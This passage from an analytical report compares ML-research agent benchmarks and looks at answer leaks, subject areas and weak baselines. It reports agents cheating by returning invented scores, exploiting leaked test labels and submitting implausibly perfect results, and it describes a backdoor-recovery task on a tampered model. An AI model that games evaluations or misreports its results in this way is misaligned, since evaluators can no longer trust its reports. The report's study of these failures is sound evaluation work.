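| December 2021 | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| May 2022 | 0.972 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

In each contest, the score thresholds for bronze, silver and gold are the same to three decimal places, so an agent tends to win either gold or nothing. The agent in *Why Solve It Twice?* won nothing in the May contest with a score of 0.9963, but won gold in the December contest with 0.963.

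The December result is suspiciously good. ScienceFlow scored 0.962 in that contest, so both agents beat the gold threshold by at least twice the gap between that threshold and the median score. If the test rows set aside from the public training data are even slightly easier to predict than Kaggle's hidden ones, an ordinary solution could win gold. The maintainers list three contests with crowded leaderboards, these two and one on toxic comments.

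Medals can also put agents in the wrong order. *MLE-World* compared six versions of an agent on 17 competitions. The versions won 17 of their 31 golds in a single competition and no medals in nine others. One version's gold rate was 9.8 percentage points higher than another's, but the average share of human teams it beat was 4.4 points lower. *MLE-World* therefore bases its conclusions on the average share of teams beaten. Upgini's *MLE-Bench Tabular Leaderboard* replaces medals with normalised scores.

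### Leaked answers

The documented leaks of test answers affect four competitions:

| Competition | Level | Source of the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for free pizza | Low | A field that names the giver |
| Gesture recognition | Medium | Data files that contain the test labels |
| Kidney segmentation | Medium | A file accompanying each test image |
| Smartphone positioning | High | Log files from the test drives |

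The maintainers say that the leaks make it trivial to get a perfect score in the pizza requests and smartphone positioning competitions, and a nearly perfect one in the kidney segmentation competition. Other competitions have faults that are not direct leaks. For example, the same speakers appear in the training and test data of a competition on recognising spoken words.

The two entries marked for using leaked answers are Disarray, which has the highest overall medal rate at 77.8%, and LoongFlow, at 62.7%. *ScienceFlow* excludes both when it presents 70.2% as the best result.

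The four known leaks cannot account for all of Disarray's lead. They affect 5.3% of the competitions, so Disarray would still have medals in about 72% without the four it won there. Its result is most striking on high competitions, where it scored 71.1% against MLEvolve's 42.2%. The difference amounts to more than four competitions, and only one high competition has a documented leak. Disarray combined four models from three companies and may have been better. It may also have used leaks that nobody has listed. Outsiders cannot easily check, because its makers have released grading reports but no source code.

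An unmarked entry may still have used a leak, because the maintainers rely on developers to report this. Scores sometimes help to identify such cases. ScienceFlow scored 0.77 on the pizza competition, far from the perfect score that the leak allows, so it evidently did not exploit that one. Kidney segmentation is harder to judge. ScienceFlow won its first medal there in 27 minutes, its fastest among those 22 medium competitions, and scored 0.968, compared with 0.949 for both Claude Code and Praxist. It may have found a good method quickly or used the extra file.

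The maintainers plan to archive the current leaderboard and label results by version when the repaired second version appears. Meanwhile, researchers have kept using the original competitions. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (November 2026) analyses ten of them under the old low and medium labels, including the pizza competition, which the maintainers say should be dropped.

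## Subject area as a predictor

A task's subject area is easy to identify before work starts. If agents were reliably good at tabular data and bad at images, subject area alone would predict much of an agent's result. MLE-bench has too few competitions in some categories to test this well. Two benchmarks from 2026 allow a better test because each covers several areas and scores all its tasks by the same procedure.

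### Improving published research code

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) takes 48 tasks from Papers With Code, a catalogue that links research papers to their code, data and reported results. Selection began with about 380 candidates published after January 2024. Workers spent 15 to 20 minutes on each repository, trying to install the software, find the data and start training on one GPU. The screening excluded repositories that crashed, had inaccessible data or needed more than 24 hours of training.

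In each task, the agent receives a paper, its code and data, and the paper's reported result, which is the baseline. The score is the agent's percentage gain over the baseline, or zero if there is no gain. A run succeeds if it makes any gain. This is a much lower bar than a Kaggle medal, because even a 0.1% improvement counts and there is no human result above the baseline to compare the agent with.

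The two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, date from 2025. Each worked in two scaffolds. Modular, adapted from a design by the evaluation organisation METR, prompts the model, checks or chooses among its outputs, and executes the result. ARG, which Moukpe and colleagues designed, searches a tree of candidate solutions. It backtracks from dead ends, keeps the most promising branches and analyses failures before trying again. Each combination of model and scaffold had four runs of up to six hours on each task.

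These are the shares of runs that beat the baseline, in percent:

| Area | Tasks | Claude, Modular | Claude, ARG | GPT-5, Modular | GPT-5, ARG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 100.0 |
| Tabular and other | 9 | 25.0 | 52.8 | 25.0 | 58.3 |
| Time series | 8 | 25.0 | 18.8 | 6.2 | 40.6 |
| Vision | 23 | 27.2 | 26.1 | 6.5 | 23.9 |
| Graphs and molecules | 7 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
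| All | 48 | 24.5 | 30.2 | 9.4 | 33.9 |

The language row covers a single task, summarising news articles, so it provides almost no evidence about language problems in general. Of the other four areas, "tabular and other" was clearly the easiest for both models when they used ARG, and graphs and molecules the hardest. GPT-5 did better on time series than on vision, while Claude did better on vision.

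Some of these differences rest on very few runs. With ARG, GPT-5 succeeded in 5 of its 28 runs on graphs and molecules, and it would have succeeded in 6 or 7 if it had matched its success rate on vision. Its lead over Claude in time series is 7 runs, and 5 of those come from two tasks.

Subject area helps a little in predicting whether a run will succeed. For GPT-5 with ARG, always guessing failure is right 66% of the time, and making the best guess for each area is right 71% of the time. For Claude, the figures are 70% and 73%. The human-hours label helped about as much on Kaggle competitions in most years. Guessing from GPT-5's usual result on each task would be right 84% of the time. Part of that gain comes from having only four runs per task, since the same calculation would give about 73% even if every task were equally hard. The rest reflects real differences between tasks that the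 area label doesn't capture.

### Differences within an area

With ARG, GPT-5 had a success rate of 0% on 12 of the 23 vision tasks and 100% on two. Its average on the nine "tabular and other" tasks was 58.3%, but it succeeded in every attempt on four of them and in one of four attempts on each of the other five.

The four tasks with perfect records use data on share prices, house prices, drug toxicity and hospital patients. The five harder tasks include recommending places to visit, recognising gestures from wireless signals and learning several datasets in sequence. Most of these five have little to do with tables and fall under the "other" part of the label.

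Results also vary between tasks that use the same dataset. Each row in the next table is a published method that the agent had to improve. The figures are success rates with ARG, in percent.

| Dataset | Published method | Claude | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (photographs of clothes) | Continued fraction | 75 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Energize | 75 | 50 |
| Fashion-MNIST | GECCO | 0 | 0 |
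| Kvasir-SEG (images of polyps in the gut) | YOLO-SAM 2 | 25 | 75 |
| Kvasir-SEG | EffiSegNet | 50 | 25 |
| Kvasir-SEG | EMCAD | 0 | 0 |
| ETTh1 (readings from electricity transformers) | AMD | 0 | 75 |
| ETTh1 | SparseTSF | 0 | 25 |
| ETTh1 | SOFTS | 0 | 0 |

The AMD and SOFTS tasks are especially similar, since both require forecasts 336 steps ahead on the same data. In longer runs, GPT-5 succeeded on both every time, but its average gain was 40% over AMD's published result and under 2% over SOFTS's. Their shared subject can't explain this difference. Either one published result was much easier to beat than the other, or the agents measured their forecasts differently from the papers.

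Both models failed seven of the 48 tasks in both scaffolds, in short runs and long ones. Four of the seven are in vision, including all three tasks on the CIFAR image datasets. Two involve graphs or molecules, and one involves forecasting electricity use.

The rates for each area also depend on how the benchmark's makers divided the tasks. Moukpe and colleagues do not list which tasks belong to which area, but one division reproduces all the published rates. It puts ClinTox, a dataset of drug molecules, and Office-31, a dataset of photographs of office objects, under "tabular and other". If ClinTox moved to molecules and Office-31 to vision, GPT-5's rate on graphs and molecules would rise from 17.9% to 28.1%, ahead of vision at 24.0%. Claude's rate on graphs and molecules would also be higher than its rate on vision, so graphs and molecules would no longer look like the hardest area for either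 model.

The size of the gains is even more uneven than the success rate. Moukpe and colleagues tested eight configurations, counting the two run lengths separately. In each, the five highest-scoring tasks accounted for 58% to 98% of the total improvement. In six of the eight, the median task showed no improvement.

For GPT-5 with ARG in six-hour runs, the average gain was 10.3%, and 69% of the total came from five tasks:

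- hospital patient records, with an average gain of 96%
- news summaries, 79%
- video summaries, 73%
- finding straight lines in photographs, 50%
- weather forecasts, 44%.

These five large gains come from four different areas, so they do not suggest that GPT-5 excels in one particular subject. Two of them each depend on a single successful run. Only one of the four video-summary runs succeeded, so its gain must have been about 293%, and the only successful line-finding run gained about 201%. Gains this large over a recently published method are more likely to come from a change in how the agent measured its result than from a better model.

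One result on the language task is certainly wrong. GPT-5 with the Modular scaffold succeeded in one of its four runs, and its average gain over all four was 66.2%, so the successful run must have beaten the baseline by 265%. The baseline scored 27.4 on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's wording follows a reference summary. The successful run therefore scored 100, which requires reproducing the reference summaries word for word. The benchmark's audit for cheating did not flag the run.

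### How the scaffold changes the order

Switching the scaffold from Modular to ARG raised GPT-5's success rate in every area. In time series, the rate rose from 6.2% to 40.6%. This 34-point increase is nearly as large as the 40-point gap between GPT-5's rates on tabular tasks and on molecules. For GPT-5 runs on forecasting problems, the scaffold predicts the outcome better than the subject does.

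Claude's results changed less. Its rate doubled on "tabular and other", stayed the same on graphs and molecules, and fell slightly in vision and time series. With Modular, its rates in all four multi-task areas were within ten points, with vision narrowly the highest.

Claude's Modular figures are doubtful, however, because the success counts and average gains for individual tasks contradict each other. Weather forecasting is listed with four successes out of four but an average gain of zero. So is spotting defective factory products, where the audit flagged every run for cheating. Another image task has one success and no gain, and the house-price task has no successes but an average gain of 35%.

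If the gains are right and the success counts are wrong, Claude's success rate with Modular would be as high as 36% on "tabular and other", about 22% in vision and 12.5% in time series. Tabular tasks would then have the highest success rate with either scaffold, and ARG would have raised Claude's rate in time series instead of lowering it.

ARG's settings also varied by task. For example, Moukpe and colleagues allowed it between 25 and 500 iterations, depending on what they considered appropriate. Some of the differences between subject areas may therefore reflect how they configured the search. They did not test the parts of ARG separately, so the cause of its advantage is unknown.

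The scaffolds also differed in how often agents cheated, for example by returning an invented score. The audit checked the code and the files that real training leaves behind, and used a language model to read the log. It flagged 33.3% of Claude's six-hour runs in Modular and 10.9% of GPT-5's, but none in ARG. Moukpe and colleagues warn that this does not show that ARG prevents cheating. They did not measure the audit's error rate, but it missed at least one bad result, the perfect summarisation score.

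Subject area had little to do with cheating. Claude's cheating rate in Modular ranged from 25% to 35% across the four multi-task areas, and GPT-5's ranged from 8% to 15%.

The ranking of subject areas changed again in longer runs. When GPT-5 had twelve hours with ARG, its rate on graphs and molecules rose to 43%, above its 41% in vision.

### Twelve areas compared with human methods

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of research ability than beating one published number. It has 140 tasks in 12 areas. In each task, the agent must produce a better version of one component, such as a training objective or an optimiser (the rule by which a network adjusts its weights during training), and can edit only the code for that component. Tasks that involve designing a model have a limit on the model's size, so the agent cannot win just by making it bigger.

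For every task, Lyu and colleagues rebuilt at least three strong human methods in the same code, including the best one they could reproduce. They accepted a task only if each method matched its published performance. When a problem needed too much computing power at its original size, they used smaller models or less data, but required the human methods to rank in the same order as in the published work.

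Each task also has at least three settings, which may be different datasets, environments or model sizes. An agent has at most 20 actions and three tests before it submits. It can read the full code of the human methods but cannot search the web.

The scoring uses the weakest and strongest human methods as fixed points. On each metric, the weakest scores 0 and the strongest 50. For metrics with no upper limit, the formula is equivalent to:

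score = 100 × (2 ÷ (1 + 3^(−g)) − 1)

Here g is the agent's gain over the weakest method divided by the strongest method's gain over the weakest. An agent that matches the strongest method has g = 1 and scores 50. An agent with half that gain scores about 27, and one with twice that gain scores 80. Each further improvement adds fewer points, and the score never quite reaches 100.

Metrics with a natural limit, such as accuracy, have a different curve, on which a result at the limit scores 100. If the weakest method classifies 60% of images correctly and the strongest 80%, an agent that reaches 90% scores 75.

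Lyu and colleagues average the metrics within each setting and then take the geometric mean across settings, which lowers the task score when results are uneven. An agent that scores 80, 80 and 10 in three settings gets 40 for the task, although the ordinary average is 57. A zero in any setting makes the task score zero.

The human reference is the strongest human method's score, calculated the same way. It is usually below 50 because the best method may differ from one setting to the next. It can exceed 50 if a method reaches the theoretical maximum on some metric.

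The next table compares the human reference in each area with the highest score among five agents, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.6 Plus, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The last column shows the average score of all five agents.

| Area | Tasks | Human reference | Best agent | Difference | Average agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation and theory | 13 | 41.3 | 50.1 (Claude) | +8.8 | 39.2 |
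| Robotics | 12 | 41.7 | 45.6 (Claude) | +3.9 | 29.8 |
| Deep learning | 11 | 41.3 | 44.8 (Gemini) | +3.5 | 35.9 |
| Language models | 18 | 43.7 | 43.8 (Gemini) | +0.1 | 38.5 |
| Systems and efficiency | 10 | 45.6 | 41.9 (Claude) | −3.7 | 29.8 |
| Classical and adaptive learning | 14 | 41.3 | 36.6 (Claude) | −4.7 | 28.4 |
| Trustworthy learning | 8 | 45.6 | 39.4 (GPT-5.4) | −6.2 | 31.6 |
| Vision and generation | 11 | 41.3 | 34.4 (Gemini) | −6.9 | 25.5 |
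| Reinforcement learning | 13 | 35.2 | 28.2 (Claude) | −7.0 | 18.6 |
| Structured and causal reasoning | 10 | 47.6 | 39.9 (Claude) | −7.7 | 28.6 |
| Time series | 10 | 42.8 | 34.7 (Gemini) | −8.1 | 25.3 |
| AI for science | 10 | 43.3 | 34.4 (Gemini) | −8.9 | 24.8 |

The best agent beat the human reference in optimisation, robotics and deep learning (here, topics such as network architectures and loss functions). It tied in language models and fell short in the other eight areas. The shortfalls are notable because an agent could have roughly matched the human reference by copying the strongest method it was shown, although its instructions were to come up with a new one.

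Picking the best of five agents in each area after seeing the scores makes agents look better than they are. Nobody choosing a model in advance would have known to use Claude for robotics and Gemini for deep learning. The best scores in the table average 39.5 over the 12 areas, while Claude, the best single agent, averages 36.0 and the human reference averages 42.6. Claude beat the reference in only two areas, and the average agent did not beat it in any area.

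The agents' lead over the human reference is most convincing in optimisation, where Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini all beat it. In robotics, only Claude beat the reference, and the next-best agent scored almost ten points below it. There were 12 robotics tasks, so Claude would lose its lead if it scored 47 points lower on one of them. A drop that large is possible because failure in a single setting can reduce a task's score to zero.

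Agents' scores and the human reference were both lowest in reinforcement learning. Structured and causal reasoning was the hardest area when measured by the gap between the average agent and the reference, which was 19 points, and AI for science was close behind. The figure for reinforcement learning is still useful because MLGym's reinforcement learning tasks have no human results for comparison.

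Two of the areas include subjects that agents struggled with in MLRC-Bench, unlearning in trustworthy learning and few-shot learning in classical and adaptive learning. The best agents were below the human reference in both areas. But each area's average also covers other topics, such as defences against attacks and training on data that stays on many separate devices, so neither average shows how well agents now do at unlearning or few-shot learning.

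Area labels explain more of the results here than in DeltaML-Bench. They account for about 41% of the variation among the five agents' 60 scores across the 12 areas, while the choice of model accounts for about 31%. But each score is an average over eight to 18 tasks, which hides differences within areas.

The ranking of subject areas also changes as an agent works. Claude scored lowest in vision on its first test, at 12.7. By its final submission, its vision score had risen to 31.2, higher than in time series, reinforcement learning, AI for science and trustworthy learning.

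Newer models have higher overall scores. *Auto-Research「终极大考」* (2026), an August article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that totals on the public leaderboard had kept rising since the paper appeared but were still low.

In July, the Chinese company Moonshot published a model card, *Kimi K3*, with scores on a 30-task subset of the benchmark. Claude Fable 5 scored 49.9, Kimi K3 48.3, GPT-5.6 Sol 46.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 42.8. All four scored above 42.6, the human reference for the full benchmark. This comparison is only approximate, because the subset has its own human reference and the models used different scaffolds.

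Some of the gaps in the table have probably closed since May, but it is unclear which ones because the newer scores are overall figures. Even a breakdown by subject area would be weak evidence, because 30 tasks across 12 areas is only two or three per area.

### Where the rankings disagree

Agents had difficulty with graph and molecule problems in both benchmarks. In DeltaML-Bench, these were the hardest tasks for both models when the models used ARG. Lyu and colleagues split similar problems between AI for science, which covers molecules and proteins, and structured and causal reasoning, which includes learning from graphs. The average agent was furthest behind the human reference in those two areas.

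Results for time series differ between DeltaML-Bench and MLS-Bench. In DeltaML-Bench, time series was GPT-5's second-best area with ARG among those with more than one task, and its success rate there was above its overall rate. In MLS-Bench, time series is the second-worst area by the best agent's distance from the human reference. The difference depends on which model's DeltaML-Bench results are used, because Claude Sonnet 4 with ARG had a low success rate on time series, which is closer to the MLS-Bench result.

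It is even less clear whether tabular data is easy or hard for agents. It was the easiest area with more than one task in DeltaML-Bench, but ScienceFlow did worse on it than on any other type of data in low-complexity Kaggle competitions. MLS-Bench has no tabular area.

Different definitions of success can explain much of this. In DeltaML-Bench, any improvement on one paper's result counts as a success. On Kaggle, an agent may have to outrank most of its many competitors. A blend of several models could easily pass the first test and fail the second. The forecasting results may differ for a similar reason. A DeltaML-Bench agent can tune a whole program to one dataset, while an MLS-Bench agent has to improve one component so that it works in at least three settings.

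The labels also follow different principles. Moukpe and colleagues mostly group tasks by the type of data, while Lyu and colleagues often group them by the part of the system that the agent has to improve. For example, neither Claude Sonnet 4 nor GPT-5 ever succeeded at a CIFAR-10 task in DeltaML-Bench that is built on FSGDM, a method for training neural networks. The task is labelled as vision because the network classifies photographs, but in MLS-Bench, work on such methods comes under optimisation, the agents' best area.

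Broad scientific labels have the same problem. AI for science in MLS-Bench includes both reconstructing images of black holes and predicting how antibodies bind to their targets. FrontisAI's *NatureBench* has 90 machine learning tasks in six scientific fields, taken from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. With four hours per task and no web search, the most successful of ten agents matched or beat the published result on 47.8% of tasks. Each agent beat it by more than 10% on at most 17.8% of tasks. A single label for all these tasks would be a poor predictor of success on any one of them, because the best agent succeeded on nearly half and failed on the rest.

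Smaller benchmarks are unlikely to show whether subject area predicts success. AIRS-Bench, another collection from 2026, has 20 tasks in seven categories, or about three in each. An average over three tasks depends heavily on which three are chosen, since the same agent had success rates of 0%, 50% and 100% on Fashion-MNIST tasks alone.

Subject area predicts an agent's success best when the benchmark, model and scaffold stay the same. Under those conditions, it was reasonable to expect GPT-5 to do better on house prices than on molecules. Subject area is much less reliable as a predictor for a new problem, where the published method the agent has to beat may matter more than the kind of data.

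## Weak baselines and easy gains

How much an agent can improve a program depends on how good the program was to begin with. The room for improvement is the gap between the supplied solution, or baseline, and the best known result on the same task. A large improvement may therefore reflect a weak baseline more than a capable agent.

Suppose a baseline labels 50% of a set of photographs correctly and the best known method labels 96%. Some of those 46 points come from changes almost any practitioner would make, such as training for longer, using a deeper network or adding mirrored copies of the photographs. The rest come from methods few people would think of. If the ordinary changes are worth 40 points, an agent with no ideas of its own gains 40 points by making them, but the same agent gains nothing if the baseline already includes them.

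Measuring the gap closed does not remove this problem, because easy gains count as much as hard ones. The agent with no ideas of its own would close 87% of the gap. Knowing how both the baseline and ordinary methods score on the task helps in judging an agent.

### MLGym's tasks outside reinforcement learning

Ten of MLGym's 13 tasks are outside reinforcement learning, and many of their baselines are very simple. The house-price baseline is a ridge regression (a basic linear model) with little data preparation, and the Fashion-MNIST baseline is a two-layer network.

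Nathani and colleagues tested five models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1-preview. The table gives the best score any of them reached at any point in four runs.

| Task | Measure | Baseline | Best attempt | Models that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy | 0.497 | 0.895 (Claude) | 5 of 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 0.783 | 0.945 (Claude) | 5 of 5 |
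| Image captioning | BLEU | 0.279 | 0.298 (Claude) | 2 of 5 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Accuracy | 0.525 | 0.838 (Gemini) | 5 of 5 |
| Language modelling | Loss (lower is better) | 4.673 | 3.966 (o1-preview) | 4 of 5 |
| House prices | R² | 0.880 | 0.931 (o1-preview) | 5 of 5 |
| 3-SAT logic puzzles | Seconds (lower is better) | 16.158 | 13.652 (o1-preview) | 5 of 5 |
| Battle of the Sexes | Average payoff | 1.023 | 1.444 (o1-preview) | 5 of 5 |
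| Prisoner's Dilemma | Average payoff | 2.372 | 2.632 (Llama) | 5 of 5 |
| Colonel Blotto | Average score | −0.248 | 0.576 (Claude) | 5 of 5 |

The models beat the baseline in 46 of the 50 combinations of model and task. Nathani and colleagues found that the gains usually came from better settings, such as a different learning rate, and that no model produced a new algorithm or network design.

MNLI is a good example of an easy gain. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The agent starts with BERT, a language model from 2018, and code that trains it for the task. The supplied code reaches only 52.5% accuracy. The best agent raises this to 83.8%, but BERT was already known to reach about 84% with ordinary settings.

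In language modelling, the loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A loss of 4.673 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 107 equally likely options. At a loss of 3.966, the number of options falls to about 53. Llama never produced a valid solution.

A weak baseline did not always lead to a large gain. In 3-SAT, the agent writes the rule a puzzle solver uses to pick the next variable to try. The baseline picks at random, yet the best attempt reduced solving time by only 16%. The agent cannot change the rest of the solver, which may limit how much time a better rule can save.

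Agents did worst on image captioning, which is scored by BLEU, a measure of how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. GPT-4o, Gemini and o1-preview scored between 0.131 and 0.176, well below the baseline's 0.279. Claude reached 0.298 during a run, but its best final submission scored 0.125, so Llama was the only model to submit anything better than the baseline. The agent has to write the modelling code and choose the network's design, so it has many ways to make a working program worse.

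### Games against a visible opponent

The three game tasks are easy for a different reason: the agent can read its opponent's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. A player facing an unknown opponent has to work out how it will react, but in MLGym the agent can open the file containing the opponent's rules, which mix random choices with simple reactions to the previous round. The agent can then simulate different strategies and keep the one with the highest average payoff.

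Battle of the Sexes, in which the players want to meet but prefer different venues, has a similar opponent. In Colonel Blotto, both sides divide troops among several battlefields, and the opponent does so at random. The five models' best attempts at the Prisoner's Dilemma all scored between 2.567 and 2.632. Llama had the best score in that game, although it had the worst result on CIFAR-10.

Claude's score of 0.576 in Colonel Blotto is probably unreliable. Its best submission scored 0.228, and the best submission from any model scored 0.247. The opponent plays at random, so scores can vary by luck from one evaluation to the next.

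Agents could also check their test scores while they worked and keep whichever version happened to do best. This cannot explain the largest gains. Claude gained almost 40 percentage points on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images, so the standard error is only about 0.3 points for a classifier with about 90% accuracy. Repeated checking matters more on tasks such as captioning, where the gain was 0.019.

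### How the baseline changes the CIFAR-10 result

Nathani and colleagues give no human result for CIFAR-10. With an illustrative reference accuracy of 0.96, Claude's result would be:

gap closed = (0.895 − 0.497) ÷ (0.96 − 0.497) × 100 = 86

The next table keeps Claude's accuracy at 0.895 and changes the baseline and the reference.

| Baseline accuracy | Gap closed, reference 0.96 | Gap closed, reference 0.994 |
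|---|---|---|
| 0.497 | 86 | 80 |
| 0.70 | 75 | 66 |
| 0.85 | 41 | 31 |
| 0.90 | −8 | −5 |

The classifier is the same in every row, so it always falls 6.5 points short of a reference of 0.96. That shortfall is a small part of the 46.3-point gap between the original baseline and the reference, but more than half of the 11-point gap when the baseline is 0.85. Raising the reference to 0.994 makes little difference when the baseline is poor, because it adds only 3.4 points to a large gap.

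GPT-4o's best CIFAR-10 classifier reached only 73.3% accuracy. With a reference accuracy of 96%, it would still close 51% of the gap between the baseline and the reference, more than any agent managed on the seven competitions in MLRC-Bench.

### Results on the same tasks in 2026

In *MELD*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran five agent systems on eight of these ten tasks and measured a reference result for each task. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the code in all five systems and supplies the ideas in three. In the other two, the ideas come from a small Qwen3 model that continues training during the task. Stronger models exist in 2026, so the results are a conservative guide to what agents can now do.

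The table shows the best average over three runs from any of the five systems. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Task | Baseline | Best system, October 2026 | Reference | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.497 | 0.963 | 0.994 | 94 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.848 | 0.957 | 0.968 | 91 |
| MNLI | 0.525 | 0.842 | 0.925 | 79 |
| Colonel Blotto | −0.248 | 0.254 | 0.500 | 67 |
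| Battle of the Sexes | 1.023 | 1.447 | 1.667 | 66 |
| Language modelling (loss) | 4.238 | 3.663 | 3.280 | 60 |
| House prices | 0.880 | 0.943 | 0.990 | 57 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2.372 | 2.646 | 3.000 | 44 |

Two of the baselines differ from the original ones. The starting loss in language modelling is 4.238 instead of 4.673, and the starting accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is 0.848 instead of 0.783. In language modelling, o1-preview's old loss of 3.966 closes 51% of the gap between the original baseline and the reference loss of 3.280, but only 28% of the gap between the new baseline and the reference.

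Image classification is now close to the reference, although the best CIFAR-10 system still makes about six times as many mistakes (3.7% against 0.6%).

Language modelling is the clearest example of a task that remains hard. The starter code comes from a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. People have reached this reference loss, though they used eight high-end GPUs. The house-price task may also leave room for improvement, since the five systems scored between 0.924 and 0.943.

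The low figure for the Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to interpret. All five systems scored between 2.636 and 2.646, barely above Llama's 2.632 from 2024. In Battle of the Sexes they scored between 1.445 and 1.447, where the earlier best was 1.444. Such different systems probably score almost the same because they have found close to the best reply to that opponent, so the reference score may be unattainable. Scores on MNLI also level off, at about 84%, which is what BERT normally achieves.

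Tang and colleagues also had agents predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic, a task that is not among the original 13. The baseline is right 76.6% of the time, the reference 83.0% and the best system 97.2%, so that system closed 322% of the gap between the baseline and the reference. The passengers' fates are public, so leaked answers are a more likely explanation than a better model. The system's published average over 12 tasks is 0.745, on a scale where the reference is 1. This average matches the individual scores only if the Titanic score is capped at 1. Without the cap, this one task would raise the average to 0.93.

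*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) includes the remaining two tasks, captioning and 3-SAT, in a test of small Qwen3 models. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.323 on captioning over three runs, better than any model in 2024. The same model failed to produce a valid CIFAR-10 solution in three attempts, so captioning no longer looks unusually difficult, but without a human reference it is unclear how much room for improvement remains.

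For 3-SAT, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 11.6 seconds and o1-preview averaged 13.7. Solving times depend on the computer, so this is not clearly an improvement. In other experiments by Cai and colleagues, agents' times on the same task were between 17 and 20 seconds.

Cai and colleagues then trained these models on recordings of GPT-5 working on other machine learning tasks. Some of the trained models' scores are implausibly high. On captioning, the 14-billion-parameter model's average and spread are consistent with two runs scoring a perfect BLEU of 1, which would require captions that match human ones word for word. Its CIFAR-10 results are consistent with two runs at 100% accuracy, above the 99.4% reference. The CIFAR-10 test labels are public, so an agent could have copied them.

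The trained 4-billion-parameter model also averaged 3.388 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1.804 in Battle of the Sexes, above both references. A fault or an exploit is a more likely explanation than plateaus that sit below the true limits, because the same experiments produced perfect scores elsewhere.

### Backdoor recovery

A near-random baseline helps explain one of the two best results in MLRC-Bench. The task uses a language model that has been tampered with so that hidden phrases trigger it to write malicious code. The agent has to recover the phrase for each kind of malicious code, using at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words). The score depends on how closely the recovered phrases resemble the real ones and whether they have the same effect.

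The supplied method, GCG, searches for a phrase by repeatedly swapping tokens. Zhang and colleagues describe its results as essentially random and think this made it easier for agents to improve on them. A method that extracts even a little information about the real phrases should do better than GCG.

Percentage improvements are especially misleading when the baseline is weak. Claude scored 247.9% higher than the baseline, but if the baseline had scored 2 out of 100, the same percentage would mean a score of only about 7. The gap closed is more informative because it measures Claude's gain as a share of the top human's. Claude closed 39.9% of the gap, so it did more than beat a weak baseline. Agents can still lose to a near-random method, though, and GPT-4o scored slightly below it in the later rerun.

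### When agents fail despite a weak baseline

In MLRC-Bench, there is no sign that a weak baseline, meaning one that people have greatly improved on, makes a task easier for agents. Agents often did not do well on such tasks, most clearly in product recommendation, few-shot learning and action localisation. Across all seven tasks, the rank correlation between the human improvement and how much of the gap the best agent closed is −0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship, though seven tasks are too few to measure a correlation precisely.

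Newer agents show the same pattern on some Kaggle problems. Tang and colleagues gave their five systems a starting solution for each of ten MLE-bench competitions. In one, which involves predicting magnetic interactions between atoms in a molecule, the best system reduced the average error by about 7%, while the Kaggle winner's error was about 88 times smaller than the starting solution's. On a logarithmic scale, the best system closed less than 2% of the gap between the starting solution and the winner. In the competition on finding ink in ancient scrolls, the best system closed about 16% of the gap.

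All five systems beat the starting solution in all ten competitions. A weak baseline therefore seems to make it likely that an agent will improve on it, but not that the agent will come close to the best human.

Even some improvement is not guaranteed. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 generate 555 machine learning tasks, with instructions to keep each baseline simple and leave room for improvement. GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times:

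| Result of GPT-5's attempts | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently beat the baseline | 175 | 31.5% |
| Sometimes beat the baseline | 185 | 33.3% |
| Produced valid solutions but never beat it | 123 | 22.2% |
| Never produced a valid solution | 72 | 13.0% |

GPT-5 failed to improve on more than a third of the baselines it had been told to keep simple. However, some of these tasks may be faulty. The automatic check only confirmed that a task ran and returned a score, so it would have accepted a task whose baseline already had the best possible score.

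The objection is right that the room for improvement over a baseline is a poor predictor of agents' success. This does not refute the argument about routine fixes, because such fixes may close much of a large gap or almost none of it. Zhang and colleagues chose only competitions that call for a new method, so a top human score far above the baseline in their benchmark is more likely to reflect a good idea than routine fixes. MLGym has no such rule, and routine fixes account for much of what its agents gained.

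Stronger baselines seem to make gains rarer. Moukpe and colleagues used published results as baselines, and the median task showed no gain in most configurations. This was even though they tested newer models than the ones that beat MLGym's baselines in 46 of 50 cases. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the baselines may not explain the whole difference.

To test this idea, researchers would need to measure the easy part of the gap separately from agents' results, because the explanation is circular if "easy" means whatever agents gain. They could run a standard recipe on each task before any agent starts and record how much of the gap it closes. MLS-Bench comes close to this because its zero point is already a strong human method, so agents get little or no credit for routine repairs.

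## Known solutions and problems that need a new method

Agents can often improve on a weak baseline by using a published solution. On MLGym's sentence-pair task, for example, training BERT in the usual way was enough to match the agents' best score.

Some benchmark designers try to ensure that known solutions are not enough. In MLS-Bench, Lyu and colleagues supply the strong published methods, so an agent has to find something better to score well above the human reference.

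Whether a problem has a known solution depends partly on the performance target. For example, a standard network can reach 90% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs but not beat the record. A solution counts as known if it is public, even if a particular model hasn't learned it.

### Rainfall prediction

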